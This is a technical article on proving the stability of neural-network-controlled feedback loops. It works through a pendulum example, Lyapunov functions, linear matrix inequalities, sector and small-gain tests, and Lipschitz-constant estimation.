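# Certifying the stability of feedback loops controlled by neural networks

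## The feedback loop and what a stability certificate says

A feedback controller measures a physical system, applies an action, and measures again once the action has changed the system. Thermostats, autopilots and balancing robots all work this way. For most of the history of control engineering, a short formula turned each measurement into an action, but more recently engineers have trained neural networks to do this. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the feedback loop settles at a chosen resting state from a specified set of starting states. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that most learning-based controllers have no such certificate.

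### A pendulum, a network and a loop

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network to balance a pendulum upright. The pendulum is 0.5 m long and has a mass of 0.15 kg, and its motor can apply at most 0.7 newton-metres of torque. Control engineers call the physical system, in the form of its mathematical model, the *plant*. Two numbers make up this plant's *state* x: the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. Together with the motor torque u, they determine what happens next. Every 0.02 seconds the *controller*, a network written π with two hidden layers of 32 units, takes the state as input and returns a torque u = π(x). Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*:

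x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)))

Here k counts time steps and f is the plant's equation of motion. For this pendulum, a simple step-by-step approximation of Newton's law gives

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.02 ω(k)

ω(k+1) = 0.733 ω(k) + 0.392 sin θ(k) + 0.533 u(k)

with u cut off at ±0.7. The continuous-time form has a rate of change in place of the next state, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), and most of the theory exists in both forms.

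An *equilibrium* is a state xₑ where the loop stays unless disturbed: xₑ = f(xₑ, π(xₑ)). Standing upright at rest is an equilibrium only if the network's output there is exactly zero. Yin and colleagues ensured this by fixing all the network's biases at zero during training.

### Several meanings of "stable"

An equilibrium is *stable* in Lyapunov's sense if trajectories that start close to it stay close. More exactly, for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. It is *exponentially stable* if they converge at a geometric rate, so that the distance after k steps is at most C·ρᵏ times the starting distance, for some constants C and ρ < 1.

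Simple systems show how these properties differ. Under x(k+1) = −x(k), the state flips sign at every step but stays the same distance from zero, so zero is stable but not asymptotically stable. Under x(k+1) = x(k)/(1 + |x(k)|), zero is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable, because every trajectory converges to zero ever more slowly. Starting from 1, the state takes one step to halve, two steps to halve again, and four to halve a third time. Convergence alone does not imply stability. For example, a controller might bring the pendulum to rest upright from every starting state, but drive it through a full turn first after even the slightest clockwise nudge. The upright equilibrium would then be unstable, because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it would move far away before returning.

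All of these properties concern a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that may be tiny. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. For x(k+1) = ½x(k) + ½x(k)³, it is the interval between −1 and 1, so the loop converges to zero from 0.99 but diverges from 1.01. Close to zero, the cubic term is negligible and the system is approximately x(k+1) = ½x(k), which converges from any starting state. A linear approximation therefore establishes exponential stability but does not show where the region of attraction ends.

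An *invariant set* is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. Trajectories in the set need not converge. For example, under x(k+1) = −x(k), every interval centred on zero is invariant, but any nonzero state changes sign at every step without getting closer to zero.

The last property concerns disturbances. For a loop that starts at its equilibrium, with disturbance w and output y, the *L2 gain* is the largest possible ratio of the size of y to the size of w. The size of a signal is the square root of its energy, which is the sum of its squared values over time. For x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), with the state as output, the gain is 10. For the slow system above it is infinite. A single pulse of small size ε has energy ε² and produces a state whose energy is roughly ε, so the ratio grows without limit as the pulse shrinks. Slow convergence and infinite gain are also linked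 more generally. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I*, prove that for a general class of differential equations, a finite gain from disturbance to state is equivalent to exponential stability.

None of these properties is the same as safety. For example, the loop a(k+1) = 0.9a(k) + 10b(k), b(k+1) = 0.9b(k) is exponentially stable, but from a = 0, b = 1 the value of a climbs to about 39 before it decays, so the loop would hit a wall at a = 5. Conversely, a pendulum that rocks forever within two degrees of upright is not asymptotically stable but may be safe. Invariant sets come closer, because a trajectory that starts in an invariant set with no dangerous states never reaches a dangerous state.

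Stability also does not guarantee good performance. A loop with x(k+1) = 0.9999x(k) is exponentially stable, but at 0.02 seconds a step it takes more than two minutes to halve an error. Even a network that always returns zero torque makes the pendulum's hanging position exponentially stable.

### Lyapunov's direct method

Proving convergence directly would require solving the closed loop's equations for every starting state, which is infeasible when the controller is a neural network. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, from the 1890s, instead uses a single function V of the state that behaves like stored energy. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the discrete-time theorems. A convenient version uses a *sublevel set* Ω, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c for a chosen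 number c > 0.

The closed-loop map is F(x) = f(x, π(x)). Suppose F and V are continuous, Ω is bounded, and V(xₑ) = 0. Suppose also that V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other state x in Ω. Then xₑ is asymptotically stable, Ω is invariant, and Ω lies inside the region of attraction.

- Invariance: if x is in Ω, then V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so the next state is in Ω too.
- Convergence: along a trajectory V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit v. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay forever among the states with v ≤ V(x) ≤ c. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so the decrease per step has a smallest value γ > 0 on it. After more than c/γ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and since V vanishes only at xₑ, the state tends to xₑ.
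- Stability: among the states of Ω at distance ε or more from xₑ, V has a smallest value α > 0. A trajectory that starts in Ω with V below α can never get that far away, because V never rises.

The theorem needs the whole sublevel set. Bof and colleagues work with only the part inside a ball, and their argument needs one more check because a discrete-time trajectory can leave the ball in a single step and land at a point outside it where V is also small. The same problem arises when software verifies the decrease only inside a box.

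Failing to find a Lyapunov function V doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, because the method gives only a sufficient condition for stability. If the system is smooth and the equilibrium is exponentially stable, a suitable V always exists near the equilibrium. Bof and colleagues construct one by summing the squared distance from the equilibrium over the next N steps, for large enough N. This construction requires knowing the trajectories, so in practice the difficulty is finding V.

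### Quadratic functions and matrix inequalities

The most common choice is a quadratic function. With the equilibrium at zero, V(x) = x'Px, where x' is the transpose of x and P is a symmetric matrix. Requiring V(x) > 0 for all nonzero x means that P is *positive definite*. Its sublevel sets {x : x'Px ≤ c} are then ellipsoids, with axes along the eigenvectors of P and half-lengths √(c/λ), where λ is the matching eigenvalue. For a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k), the decrease condition becomes x'(A'PA − P)x < 0, so the whole stability question reduces to finding P with

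P > 0 and A'PA − P < 0

where the signs mean positive and negative definite. A solution exists exactly when all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1.

Both conditions are *linear matrix inequalities* (LMIs). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ to be positive (or negative) definite, where the matrices F are known and the numbers z are unknown. Here the unknowns are the entries of P. Minimizing a linear function subject to LMIs is a *semidefinite program* (SDP). The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so any local optimum of an SDP is also global. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) describes algorithms that solve such problems in polynomial time. Yin and colleagues use the trace of P as the objective and minimize it to enlarge the ellipsoid.

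For example, the pendulum with torque u = −θ is simple enough to check by hand. Near upright, sin θ is close to θ, and the linearized loop has A = [1, 0.02; −0.141, 0.733], where the semicolon separates the rows. With P = [19, 1; 1, 1], the Lyapunov function is V = 19θ² + 2θω + ω². Then A'PA − P ≈ [−0.262, 0.007; 0.007, −0.425], which is negative definite, so the linearized loop is stable.

The true loop contains sin θ and a motor limit. While |θ| ≤ 0.7, the motor does not reach its limit, and the ratio sin θ/θ lies between 0.92 and 1. This changes only one entry of A, from −0.141 to a number between −0.172 and −0.141. A'PA − P is negative definite at both ends of that range, and so also in between, because x'A'PAx is a convex function of the entry. Hence V falls at every step from a state with |θ| ≤ 0.7. The ellipse V ≤ 8.8 lies inside the region |θ| ≤ 0.7, so by Lyapunov's theorem every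 trajectory that starts in the ellipse converges to upright.

For a pendulum released at rest, the ellipse reaches 39 degrees. The true limit is about 72 degrees, the angle at which gravity's torque first exceeds the motor's 0.7 newton-metres. The loop also converges from starting angles between these two, but this proof does not cover them, a gap called *conservatism*.

### Simulation, and small errors inside a loop

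Simulating the loop from many starting states is much easier than certifying it, but Yin and colleagues point out that such Monte Carlo tests can investigate stability without formally guaranteeing it. Simulations cover only finitely many starts for a finite time. If 1,000 random starts all converge, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of starts drawn in the same way would fail, but we cannot tell where any failures lie. Testing a grid of starts quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows: 100 points along each axis means 10,000 runs for the pendulum and a trillion for a system with six state variables. Short runs can also miss slow divergence. Under x(k+1) = 1.0001x(k), the state grows by about 10 per cent in 1,000 steps, which is easily mistaken for numerical noise, and by a factor of 22,000 in 100,000 steps. Simulation is still the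 quickest way to find a failure, and one diverging run refutes a claim of convergence.

Small errors can also grow in a feedback loop, because each output affects the next input. A slightly altered picture can make an image classifier assign one wrong label, but it doesn't affect the next picture. In a closed loop, if one step can stretch the distance between two states by up to a factor L, then k steps can stretch it by up to Lᵏ. With L = 1.05, that is a factor of about 17,000 after 200 steps.

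A small change in the controller can make the pendulum unstable. For small angles, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 0.736θ. At a lean of 0.1 radians, the outputs of the controllers u = −0.77θ and u = −0.70θ differ by 0.007 newton-metres, or one per cent of the motor's range, so the two would be nearly identical by any measure of prediction error. Yet the first returns the pendulum to upright, while the second leaves the upright position unstable, and the pendulum drifts away until it comes to rest at a lean of about 31 degrees.

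### From Lur'e to neural controllers

The methods in this field predate neural network controllers. In the 1940s Anatoly Lur'e, V. N. Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied Lyapunov's ideas to control systems with a nonlinear actuator. In the *absolute stability problem*, which grew out of this work, a linear plant is in feedback with a nonlinear function, and the engineer knows only certain limits on that function and must prove stability for every function within them. Boyd and colleagues recount that Lur'e and his contemporaries solved the resulting inequalities by hand, which restricted them to systems with two or three state variables.

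A loop that is stable for every linear gain between two limits can still be unstable for a nonlinear function whose graph lies between the lines with those slopes. Aizerman conjectured the opposite in 1949, and Kalman proposed a version with limits on the slope in 1957. *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (LTH, 2017), a set of lecture slides from Lund, marks both conjectures as false. Popov's criterion of 1960 and the circle criterion gave correct tests that an engineer could apply using a plot of the plant's frequency response. Both use sector bounds, which limit the ratio of the function's output to its input. Many different functions share a sector, so a result that must hold for all of them tends to be conservative, as *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021) explains. In 1968 George Zames and Peter Falb published a sharper test for functions with limited slope.

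Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, brought these tests into one framework that reduces to LMIs. Their 1995 report compares the tests on one loop with a saturating actuator and an adjustable gain k. The circle criterion certifies the loop for k below 8.12 and Popov's criterion for k below 8.90. The Zames-Falb test certifies it for every positive k, but is still not exact. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, gives a stable loop that fails it.

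Most of the tools for certifying neural network controllers existed by the time engineers were trying out such controllers in the 1990s. Each unit of a network applies a fixed scalar function, such as tanh, to a weighted sum. A linear plant with the 64-unit controller of Yin and colleagues is therefore Lur'e's problem with 64 nonlinearities instead of one. According to Boyd and colleagues, the graphical criteria do not extend usefully beyond one nonlinearity, but LMIs do. Efficient solvers for LMIs date only from the late 1980s. Interest revived from about 2018, after deep networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) or by imitation began to control simulated and real machines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that by 2026 the annual competition for network-verification software had a benchmark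 on the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller.

### The parts of a complete certificate

A complete certificate specifies a model, an equilibrium, a region, a property, and the assumptions, and includes a proof object that someone else can check. For the hand-worked pendulum, the model is the pair of update equations and the equilibrium is upright at rest. The region is the ellipse V ≤ 8.8 and the property is asymptotic stability. The assumptions include exact values for mass, length and friction, perfect measurement of the state, and no disturbance. The proof object is the matrix P, and checking it takes a few multiplications.

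For larger problems, part of the proof is a computation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a network that holds a levitated iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal, which searches a whole domain for violations of a nonlinear inequality, confirms the Lyapunov conditions, and an eigenvalue calculation covers the immediate neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Any sublevel set of V inside the zone where V decreases is then an estimate of the region of attraction.

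The model of the plant needs the closest reading because a stability proof applies only to that model. In the competition benchmark, the plant is a small neural network that its designers trained to imitate a two-dimensional quadrotor, so a successful proof applies to the imitation. The pendulum certificate likewise applies only to the parameter values used in its proof. If the mass increases from 0.15 to 0.21 kg, gravity's torque at small angles becomes 1.03θ, which is more than the controller u = −θ supplies. The heavier pendulum then falls away from upright, although the proof for the lighter one remains correct.

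## The basic test: sector bounds and one matrix inequality

The hand proof for the pendulum was short because its controller was the formula u = −θ. For a trained network, V(F(x)) − V(x) contains nested layers of tanh functions, so its sign is hard to determine directly. The basic test leaves every linear part of the loop unchanged and replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function satisfies. If the resulting LMI has a solution, some quadratic V decreases at every step.

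### Separating the activations

The test applies to a linear plant, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). A network with two hidden layers computes

v₁ = W₁x + b₁, w₁ = φ(v₁)

v₂ = W₂w₁ + b₂, w₂ = φ(v₂)

u = W₃w₂ + b₃

The matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b are the biases, and φ applies one scalar activation function, such as tanh, to each entry. Let v collect all the activation inputs and w all the outputs. Apart from φ, the whole network is then one matrix multiplication, which Yin and colleagues write as

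[u; v] = N [x; w; 1], with N = [0, 0, W₃, b₃; W₁, 0, 0, b₁; 0, W₂, 0, b₂]

together with w = φ(v). Further layers extend N in the same pattern. For the pendulum's controller, with its 64 neurons, N has 65 rows and 67 columns. The nonlinearity that remains is *diagonal*, meaning that each entry of w depends only on the matching entry of v. The loop now has the form of Lur'e's problem.

Each layer uses only the outputs of earlier layers, so a single pass through the network determines v and w. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) also allow connections between neurons to form cycles. The equations for v and w might then have several solutions or none. They prove that exactly one solution exists if all eigenvalues of the matrix of absolute values of the neuron-to-neuron weights have magnitude less than 1.

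The last column of N holds the biases, and a shift of coordinates removes it. Suppose the loop has an equilibrium with values x\*, u\*, v\* and w\*. These values satisfy the same matrix equation as any other x, u, v and w, so subtracting the two equations cancels the bias column. The activation function becomes φ(v\* + Δv) − φ(v\*), where Δv is the deviation from v\*. This function is zero at Δv = 0, but it need not obey the same sector bound as φ, because a sector bound limits only the slopes of lines from the origin to the graph. The shifted function does stay in the sector if φ satisfies a slope restriction, which limits the slope of the line between any two points of the graph. Both tanh and ReLU, the function max(0, v), have slopes between 0 and 1, so their shifted versions lie in the sector [0, 1] wherever the equilibrium is. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that the global test then applies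 unchanged.

The shift requires an equilibrium, which the loop may not have if the network has biases. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, therefore compare pairs of trajectories and prove that the distance between them shrinks to zero. They also give a counterexample in which the distance shrinks to zero but the trajectories do not settle at a common point. From here on, x, u, v and w are deviations from an equilibrium, which removes the biases.

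### One inequality for each neuron

If a function lies in the sector [α, β], its output w is always between αv and βv. The differences w − αv and βv − w then have the same sign, so

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

For tanh, α = 0 and β = 1, and the inequality is w(v − w) ≥ 0. It holds because tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is smaller in size. Control engineers call such an inequality a *quadratic constraint*, because it is quadratic in the input and output and every input-output pair satisfies it.

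The constraint leaves out most of what we know about tanh. It is also satisfied by the zero function, by w = v, and by a function that jumps between these two or changes from one time step to the next. Any proof based on the constraint alone must cover all of them.

With many neurons, each constraint gets its own weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and the weighted sum is still nonnegative:

2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0

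The factor 2 only makes the matrices below tidier. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used constraints of this kind to bound the outputs that a network outside any feedback loop can produce from a set of inputs. In a feedback loop, the same constraints combine with a Lyapunov function.

### From the constraints to a matrix inequality

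With the biases removed, the matrix N reduces to three blocks, C, D and E, with u = Cw and v = Dx + Ew. For the two-layer network, C = [0, W₃], D = [W₁; 0] and E = [0, 0; W₂, 0]. The next state is x⁺, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ.

The next state is x⁺ = Ax + BCw, so for V(x) = x'Px the change in one step is

V(x⁺) − V(x) = x'(A'PA − P)x + 2x'A'PBCw + w'C'B'PBCw

For the sector [0, 1], the weighted constraints add up to

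2w'Λ(v − w) = 2w'ΛDx + 2w'ΛEw − 2w'Λw ≥ 0

Adding the two expressions and collecting terms gives one quadratic function of x and w. It is negative for every nonzero pair (x, w) exactly when

[A'PA − P, A'PBC + D'Λ; C'B'PA + ΛD, C'B'PBC + ΛE + E'Λ − 2Λ] < 0

If P > 0 and Λ ≥ 0 satisfy this inequality, then V(x⁺) − V(x) plus a nonnegative number is negative along every trajectory, so V(x⁺) − V(x) is negative. This way of including side conditions in an inequality is called the *S-procedure*. With a single constraint, a suitable weight exists whenever the decrease holds for every pair that satisfies the constraint. With several constraints, the decrease may hold even if no choice of weights proves it.

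For a fixed network, P and Λ enter the inequality linearly, so it is an LMI. For a two-state plant with the pendulum's 64-neuron controller, the matrix would have 66 rows and 67 unknowns, three in P and 64 in Λ. A solution proves that the equilibrium is exponentially stable and that the loop converges from every starting state, because the constraints hold for all inputs. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also obtain a convergence rate by replacing −P with −ρ²P in the top left block, which gives V(x(k)) ≤ ρ²ᵏV(x(0)).

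### An example with one neuron

The loop x⁺ = 0.9x − k tanh(x) has one state and one neuron, and k is now a fixed gain. Here A = 0.9, B = 1, C = −k, D = 1 and E = 0. With V = x², the LMI is

[−0.19, λ − 0.9k; λ − 0.9k, k² − 2λ] < 0

For k = 1 and λ = 1, the matrix is [−0.19, 0.1; 0.1, −1]. Its top left entry is negative and its determinant is 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18, so it is negative definite and the loop is stable. Setting λ = 0 removes the constraint, so w could be large and have the wrong sign. The matrix is then [−0.19, −0.9; −0.9, 1], which is not negative definite.

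For a general k, the determinant is positive when 0.19(2λ − k²) > (λ − 0.9k)², which rearranges to

λ² − (1.8k + 0.38)λ + k² < 0

Some λ satisfies this exactly when the quadratic has two different real roots, which requires (1.8k + 0.38)² > 4k². For k ≥ 0, taking square roots gives 1.8k + 0.38 > 2k, so the test passes when 0 ≤ k < 1.9. The weight halfway between the roots, λ = 0.9k + 0.19, then works. The test also passes for −0.1 < k < 0, where the controller pushes the state away from zero but too weakly to destabilize the loop. A different P would not help, since with one state it only rescales the matrix.

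In this example the test is almost exact. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so the loop behaves like x⁺ = (0.9 − k)x, which is unstable for k > 1.9 and for k < −0.1. The test fails for a convergent loop only at the two limits, k = 1.9 and k = −0.1.

For k = 1, the state shrinks tenfold per step near zero, but the best rate the LMI can certify is ρ = 0.9, the same as with no controller. No global certificate could do better, because the control action never exceeds 1. A state of 1,000, for example, falls only to 899 in one step.

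### Plants that are unstable without control

A sector [0, 1] for every neuron can never certify a plant that is unstable on its own. The zero function lies in that sector, so the proof would have to cover a network whose neurons all output zero. The action would then be zero too, and the state would follow x⁺ = Ax. The LMI fails for the same reason. Its top left block, A'PA − P, must be negative definite for the whole matrix to be, and that is possible with P > 0 only if all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in magnitude. For the pendulum linearized about upright, A = [1, 0.02; 0.392, 0.733] has an eigenvalue of about 1.03, so no tanh network can pass this test on that plant, however it is trained.

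A tanh network has bounded output, and no bounded controller can stabilize an unstable linear plant from every starting state, so guarantees for such plants have to be regional. Calafiore and El Ghaoui study the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1. From any state with |x| > 2, the next state has size at least 1.5|x| − 1, which is more than |x|, so no controller can bring the state back to zero. Their controller, which applies −1.5x cut off at ±1, stabilizes the plant from every state with |x| < 2, the largest interval possible. With several states, the same argument applies to the component of x that the unstable eigenvalue multiplies.

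In other cases the loop is stable but the test fails. Two ReLU neurons can produce u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which equals −x. With the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u this gives x⁺ = 0.2x, which converges from every starting point. The LMI still has no solution, because it allows both neurons to output zero at the same nonzero x. Constraints specific to ReLU can rule that out. Another example is x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x), which also converges from every starting point. Without control, the state of this plant neither grows nor decays, so the top left block is zero and the test fails.

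One remedy is a positive lower sector bound α. For example, a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones lies in the sector [0.5, 1]. With x⁺ = 1.2x − kφ(x), the test then passes for all k between 0.4 and 2.2. For tanh, a positive lower bound holds only over a limited range of inputs, so the certificate becomes local. Calafiore and El Ghaoui's controllers can also include a linear term Kx alongside the neurons. The top left block becomes (A + BK)'P(A + BK) − P, so the linear term can stabilize the plant while the neurons improve performance. However, if the motor limits the total action, the limit also applies to the linear term.

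### Why stable fixed gains are not enough

In the one-neuron example, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. Replacing tanh(x) with gx, for a fixed g between 0 and 1, gives the loop x⁺ = (0.9 − kg)x, which is stable for every such g exactly when k lies between −0.1 and 1.9. Aizerman conjectured that checking fixed gains in this way is enough to certify a loop with one nonlinearity, and Kalman conjectured the same with limits on the slope, but both conjectures are false.

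Kalman's version is true for continuous-time systems with up to three state variables. In discrete time it fails with two. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give the loop

y⁺ = 1.8y − 0.81y⁻ − 2.1 sat(y)

where y⁻ is the previous value of y and sat cuts its input off at ±1. If a linear gain gy replaces 2.1 sat(y), the loop is stable for every g from 0 up to 3.61. The slopes of 2.1 sat(y) are only 0 and 2.1, well inside that range. Even so, the loop has an oscillation that repeats every four steps: 1.276, 1.032, −1.276, −1.032. Anyone can check it with a calculator. From 1.276 followed by 1.032, the next value is 1.8 × 1.032 − 0.81 × 1.276 − 2.1 ≈ −1.276.

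The equilibrium at zero is also stable, because the loop is linear with gain 2.1 for small y. Trajectories that start near the oscillation approach it, but those that start near zero converge to zero, so simulations from small starting states would not reveal the oscillation.

The oscillation persists because the ratio of output to input varies. At |y| = 1.276 the saturated term equals about 1.65y, and at |y| = 1.032 it equals about 2.03y. Either gain would damp the motion if it stayed constant, but alternating between them sustains it. This cannot happen with one state variable, because each step multiplies the state by a number smaller than 1 in absolute value. With two state variables, a step can shrink the state in one direction and stretch it in another, and a changing gain can align the stretches from successive steps so that the state does not decay.

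The sector LMI is safe against such cases because it requires a single V to decrease under every gain in the sector, in any order. This requirement makes the test very conservative on this plant. With S in place of the factor 2.1, the LMI certifies the loop only for S below about 0.08, while oscillations of the type Heath and colleagues describe appear once S exceeds 2.035. Between the two values, neither result shows whether the loop is stable. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a general procedure for building destabilizing functions, which helps show how much of such a gap a better test could close.

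Aizerman's conjecture does hold for *positive* systems, in which states that start nonnegative remain so. *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (Montazeri Hedesh and Siami, 2024) uses this to certify neural controllers without any LMI. It multiplies the absolute values of the weight matrices to get a matrix Γ, and shows that for nonnegative inputs x the output of a tanh network without biases lies between −Γx and Γx. If the plant matrices pass two checks at these extremes, the loop is exponentially stable. For a network with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, this took 25 microseconds, against 0.68 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues. But because the range from −Γx to Γx contains zero, this test, too, works only for plants that are stable without control.

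### The small-gain test

A cruder test uses one number for the entire network. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. With the equilibrium at zero, it implies |u| ≤ L|x|. The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames proved in 1966, implies that the loop is stable if L times the plant's own gain from u to x is below 1. As an LMI, with one weight τ ≥ 0, the test is

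[A'PA − P + τL²I, A'PB; B'PA, B'PB − τI] < 0

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix has one row per state and one per control input, however large the network is.

In the one-neuron example, the Lipschitz constant of k tanh(x) is k and the plant's L2 gain, as found earlier, is 10. The small-gain test therefore passes only for k < 0.1, compared with k < 1.9 for the sector test. It is stricter because it ignores the sign of the control action. The bound |u| ≤ k|x| allows both u = −kx, which pushes the state towards zero, and u = +kx, which pushes it away and destabilizes the loop when k ≥ 0.1. A small-gain certificate thus establishes that the controller is too weak to destabilize the loop, whichever direction it pushes the state.

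Recentring the sector recovers the lost information. Any w between 0 and v equals ½v + ½z for some z with |z| ≤ |v|. Substituting this into the example gives

x⁺ = (0.9 − k/2)x − (k/2)z, with |z| ≤ |x|

so |x⁺| is at most |0.9 − k/2| + k/2 times |x|. For k ≥ 0, this factor is below 1 exactly when k < 1.9, the same limit as before. Engineers call the substitution a *loop transformation*. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies it to every neuron at once, as a first step towards an LMI that can also handle unknown network weights. In a deep network the recentring has to happen at each neuron, because a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network no longer contains the signs.

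### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The exact methods for finding L take exponential time, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). The upper bound that is quickest to compute is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This bound can be far too large. For example, the network u = tanh(x) − tanh(x) has two neurons that always cancel, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0, but each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product is 2.

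Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compute a better bound with an SDP, which they call LipSDP. They apply the quadratic constraints to differences. If Δx is the difference between two inputs and Δv, Δw and Δu are the resulting differences inside the network, the slope restriction gives Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron. An inequality of this kind, between two input-output pairs, is an *incremental quadratic constraint*. The SDP finds the smallest L² for which some weights λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

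|Δu|² − L²|Δx|² + 2 Σ λᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δw. Since the sum is nonnegative for the actual network, |Δu| ≤ L|Δx| follows. For the two cancelling neurons the SDP gives L = 1. This halves the product bound but does not reach 0, because the constraints let one neuron respond fully while its twin does not respond at all.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version with extra constraints that couple pairs of neurons, and reported that its bounds almost matched a simple lower bound on the true constant. But *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows that this version is wrong, by giving a network for which it returns a value below the true Lipschitz constant. The coupling rests on the false assumption that the difference between two neurons' changes also obeys the slope restriction. For example, if one ReLU neuron's input rises from 0 to 1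 and another's rises from −2 to 0, the inputs change by 1 and 2, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The first neuron's input changes by less than the second's but its output changes by more, which the assumed constraint forbids. The version with a separate weight for each neuron remains valid.

The SDP grows with the number of neurons, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that methods based on it still scale much worse than the product of norms. Wang and colleagues describe several compromises, including ECLipsE, which solves one small SDP per layer and gets bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Its fast variant replaces each SDP with a formula and usually gives looser bounds.

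A tighter L does not restore the sign of the action, but other incremental constraints can. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, start from a general inequality for the whole network,

[Δx; Δu]' Q [Δx; Δu] ≥ 0

and give an LMI that proves it for a chosen matrix Q. The Lipschitz bound corresponds to Q = [L²I, 0; 0, −I], whose off-diagonal blocks are zero, so the product of Δx and Δu never appears. That product is the term that distinguishes pushing the right way from pushing the wrong way. The Lyapunov decrease of the closed loop is another instance, and its Q has the off-diagonal block −A'PB. Proving the decrease in this form keeps the sign.

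Wang and colleagues use this to build an intermediate test. They split the full LMI into one inequality for the plant and another for the network, linked by three shared matrices that serve as the blocks of Q. Fixing these matrices at their Lipschitz values gives the small-gain test exactly. Leaving them partly free keeps some of the interaction between plant and network, while the size of the LMI depends only on the last two layers. In their formulation, which treats the last hidden layer as the network's output, a two-state plant and ten layers of 32 neurons give a full LMI with 322 rows, a small-gain LMI with 34, and a main inequality for the intermediate test with 66.

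## Certifying a region: local bounds and the region of attraction

The global test fails on every unstable plant because the sector [0, 1] contains the zero function. A tanh neuron is close to the zero function only for large inputs, where the ratio tanh(v)/v is near zero. For inputs between −r and r, this ratio is smallest at the endpoints, so tanh lies in the narrower sector [α, 1] with α = tanh(r)/r. α is 0.76 for r = 1, 0.48 for r = 2 and 0.10 for r = 10.

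Such a *local sector* holds only while the input stays in range, so a proof that uses it must also show that the input stays there. Yin and colleagues use one SDP to prove both that the loop is stable and that the input stays in range. Its solution defines an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges.

### From a box to local sectors

The procedure is simplest for a tanh network without biases, with the equilibrium at zero. It starts by assuming that the input to each first-layer neuron i stays between −rᵢ and rᵢ, which the SDP later has to confirm. These ranges form a box. Since the first-layer inputs are v₁ = W₁x, each range confines the state x to a slab |Wᵢx| ≤ rᵢ, where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W₁. Larger weights make the slab narrower. For example, if a neuron's only nonzero weight is 10, on the pendulum's angle, then r = 1 keeps the angle within 0.1 radians of zero.

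*Interval bound propagation* carries these ranges through the other layers. If a tanh neuron's input lies between −r and r, its output lies between −tanh(r) and tanh(r). The input of a neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum Σ yⱼwⱼ + b of such outputs. If the range of wⱼ has centre cⱼ and half-width ρⱼ, the sum lies between

Σ yⱼcⱼ + b − Σ |yⱼ|ρⱼ and Σ yⱼcⱼ + b + Σ |yⱼ|ρⱼ

Suppose a second-layer neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.3 on two first-layer neurons, both with r = 1. Their outputs lie within ±0.762, so its input lies within ±0.8 × 0.762 = ±0.609. Its local sector therefore has α = tanh(0.609)/0.609 ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.76 in the first layer. The input reaches 0.609 only if one output is at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. If no state produces this combination, the range is wider than necessary, and the excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

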